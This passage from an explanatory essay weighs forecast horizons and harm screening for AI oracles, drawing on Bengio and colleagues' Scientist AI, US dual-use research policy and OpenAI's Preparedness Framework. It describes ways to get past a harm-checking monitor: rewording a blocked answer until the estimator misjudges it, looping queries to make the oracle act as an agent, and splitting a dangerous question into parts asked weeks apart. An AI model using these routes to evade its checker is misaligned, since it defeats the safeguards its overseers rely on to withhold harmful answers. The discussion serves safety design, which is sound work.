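Six months later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a larger design called Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and assign probabilities to possible answers, but would have no goals. One copy can answer a question as if its answer would have no effect on the world, which avoids self-fulfilling predictions. A second copy estimates the probability that revealing the answer would do harm. If that probability is above a threshold, the user doesn't get the answer.

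Using two copies separates two jobs that conflict within a single answerer. The first copy can ignore its readers, as the ideal oracle should, while the second predicts what they will do. Bengio and colleagues want the checking system to consider whether an AI's action could cause harm "either in the short-term or the long-term", but they don't specify how many years ahead it should look.

The combined system can still behave like a planner if the answering system rewords a blocked answer until one version passes, because this amounts to a search for answers the estimator misjudges. If the estimator misses one dangerous version in a thousand, at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through in a thousand attempts. The 2024 paper leaves open how to prevent a system from learning to find such loopholes, and the 2025 proposal requires the checker to be at least as capable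 as the system it checks. Operators can also limit the number of attempts and withhold the estimator's reasons.

Small risks also add up. Bengio and colleagues point out that a 10 per cent risk on each turn of their game gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 turns. If each answer had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, an answerer giving ten million answers a day would have about a 97 per cent chance of causing at least one within a year. The operators therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

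Using an estimator means accepting that some machine will reason about the distant future. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out each reply and feeding back the result. They would have another copy check such questions too, but say that technical measures alone can't remove the risk and that laws and treaties are also necessary.

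### Screening again at each later question

A dangerous technology usually takes many steps to develop, so an answerer with a short horizon may get several chances to refuse. If an answerer with a ten-year limit and good forecasting had existed in 1932, it would have explained the neutron, because the atomic bomb was about 13 years away. If asked in April 1939 how many neutrons each fission releases, it would have withheld the number, because the bomb was then just over six years away.

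This is the method's best case. Physicists get years of useful answers, and the refusals begin only when the danger is closer and clearer. The method can even work when an answer would itself bring the danger closer. If asked in 1934 to explain Fermi's puzzling results, the answerer might predict that revealing fission would lead to a bomb by 1941. That date is within its limit, so it would refuse, even though the first bomb was actually built in 1945.

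But refusing in 1939 doesn't undo the answers given in 1932. By 1939 the groups in Paris and at Columbia could measure the neutrons on their own, so a refusal would have delayed them very little.

Repeated screening works better for actions than for disclosures. A company building a dangerous factory can stop halfway, before the factory produces anything, and pull down what it has built. But half of the knowledge needed for a weapon can't be taken back once people have read it, and it is useful to anyone who can work out the rest.

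Suppose a weapon needs nine results and outsiders take a year to find each one unaided. If the answerer refuses from the start, the outsiders need nine years. If it supplies five results before refusing, they need four. Refusing later therefore delays the weapon less. The evidence that makes the danger clear to the answerer is also likely to convince other people that the remaining steps are worth taking.

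The 2026 policy requires scientists to keep checking whether their federally funded research has become the dangerous kind that the policy bans. If it may have, they must stop at once and notify their funder within 24 hours. This makes sense for an experiment, because a laboratory can stop work and destroy its samples. Publication can't be undone that way, and one possible safeguard is to tell a journal about the risks before submitting a paper.

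A refusal can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. An answerer that had discussed neutrons freely for seven years and then refused to give one number would have given its users a similar clue.

The method also needs a record of earlier answers, because someone can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and ask them weeks apart. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, since a lasting memory could help it develop hidden goals. So its operators would have to keep the record and include the relevant parts with each new question.

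Screening later questions achieves nothing if the first answer is enough to cause the harm. Manufacturers could make CFCs from what Midgley's group had found, so there was no later question to refuse. Governments still cut production, although the recipe remained public. Irreversible disclosure therefore matters less when using the knowledge requires large factories, because inspectors can find them. It matters more for something like a mirror bacterium, which could spread without further help once released.

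### How existing rules limit the harms they count

Regulators and AI companies have already had to decide which distant harms count. The main American research rules and OpenAI's criteria for tracking dangerous capabilities both do this without specifying a number of years.

*Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the definition from the 2012 policy. That policy covered biological research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge that could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. The first phrase limits the harms considered to those people can foresee. The second resembles a cap on causal steps, since it excludes knowledge that becomes dangerous only after much more work. The 2024 version dropped "directly" but still required that the misuse need little or no modification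 of the research.

In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the 2026 policy replaced them. The new policy bans research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has "a substantial risk" of achieving one. Its definition of dangerous research contains neither of the older phrases. Riskier-looking proposals that might fall under the ban go to review. For such judgements, the policy counts outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they consider possible but highly unlikely.

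A limit on probability suits slow dangers better than a limit on time. The experts whom Asimov Press cited thought mirror bacteria were decades away, yet the ban on federal funding already covers their creation. But the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. It therefore normally wouldn't cover an AI system's design for a new germ until somebody proposed to make the germ. For AI answers, the policy mostly controls the later action rather than the disclosure.

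The change is not yet complete. Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the date the policy takes effect. In July the National Institutes of Health announced that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had set its own requirements (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, which is another form of the harm caused by false alarms.

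Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an AI capability most closely if the harm it could cause meets five tests, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". "Instantaneous" is measured from when the harmful outcome happens, not from when the model gives the answer, so the test doesn't set a short horizon, though it sounds like one. If a model helps somebody make a weapon that kills thousands fifteen years later, the harm still meets this test, because the victims die at once when it is used. The ozone hole might not, because its harm built up gradually and governments could act to reverse it.

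The other tests also limit which slow dangers count. OpenAI must be able to identify a route from the capability to the harm and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe and one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021.

Applying these rules to past discoveries is only an analogy, because the American policies cover biology and OpenAI's tests cover capabilities rather than single answers. But the comparison shows how much the wording matters:

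| Rule | Neutrons released by fission, April 1939 | New refrigerant, 1928 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy: foreseeable and direct misuse | Probably not counted, because a weapon needed years of further work | Not counted |
| 2026 policy: substantial risk or non-trivial likelihood | Probably counted, given Fermi's ten per cent | Not counted |
| OpenAI (2025): identifiable route to a sudden or irreversible harm | Probably counted, because physicists could describe the route | Not counted |

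None of the rules would have caught the refrigerant, because nobody in 1928 could describe the route to the harm. The 2026 policy makes some allowance for unforeseen dangers by requiring the White House science office to review it at least every four years and consider new risks from scientific advances. If officials had reviewed a similar rule every four years from 1928, the eleventh review would have come in 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their warning.
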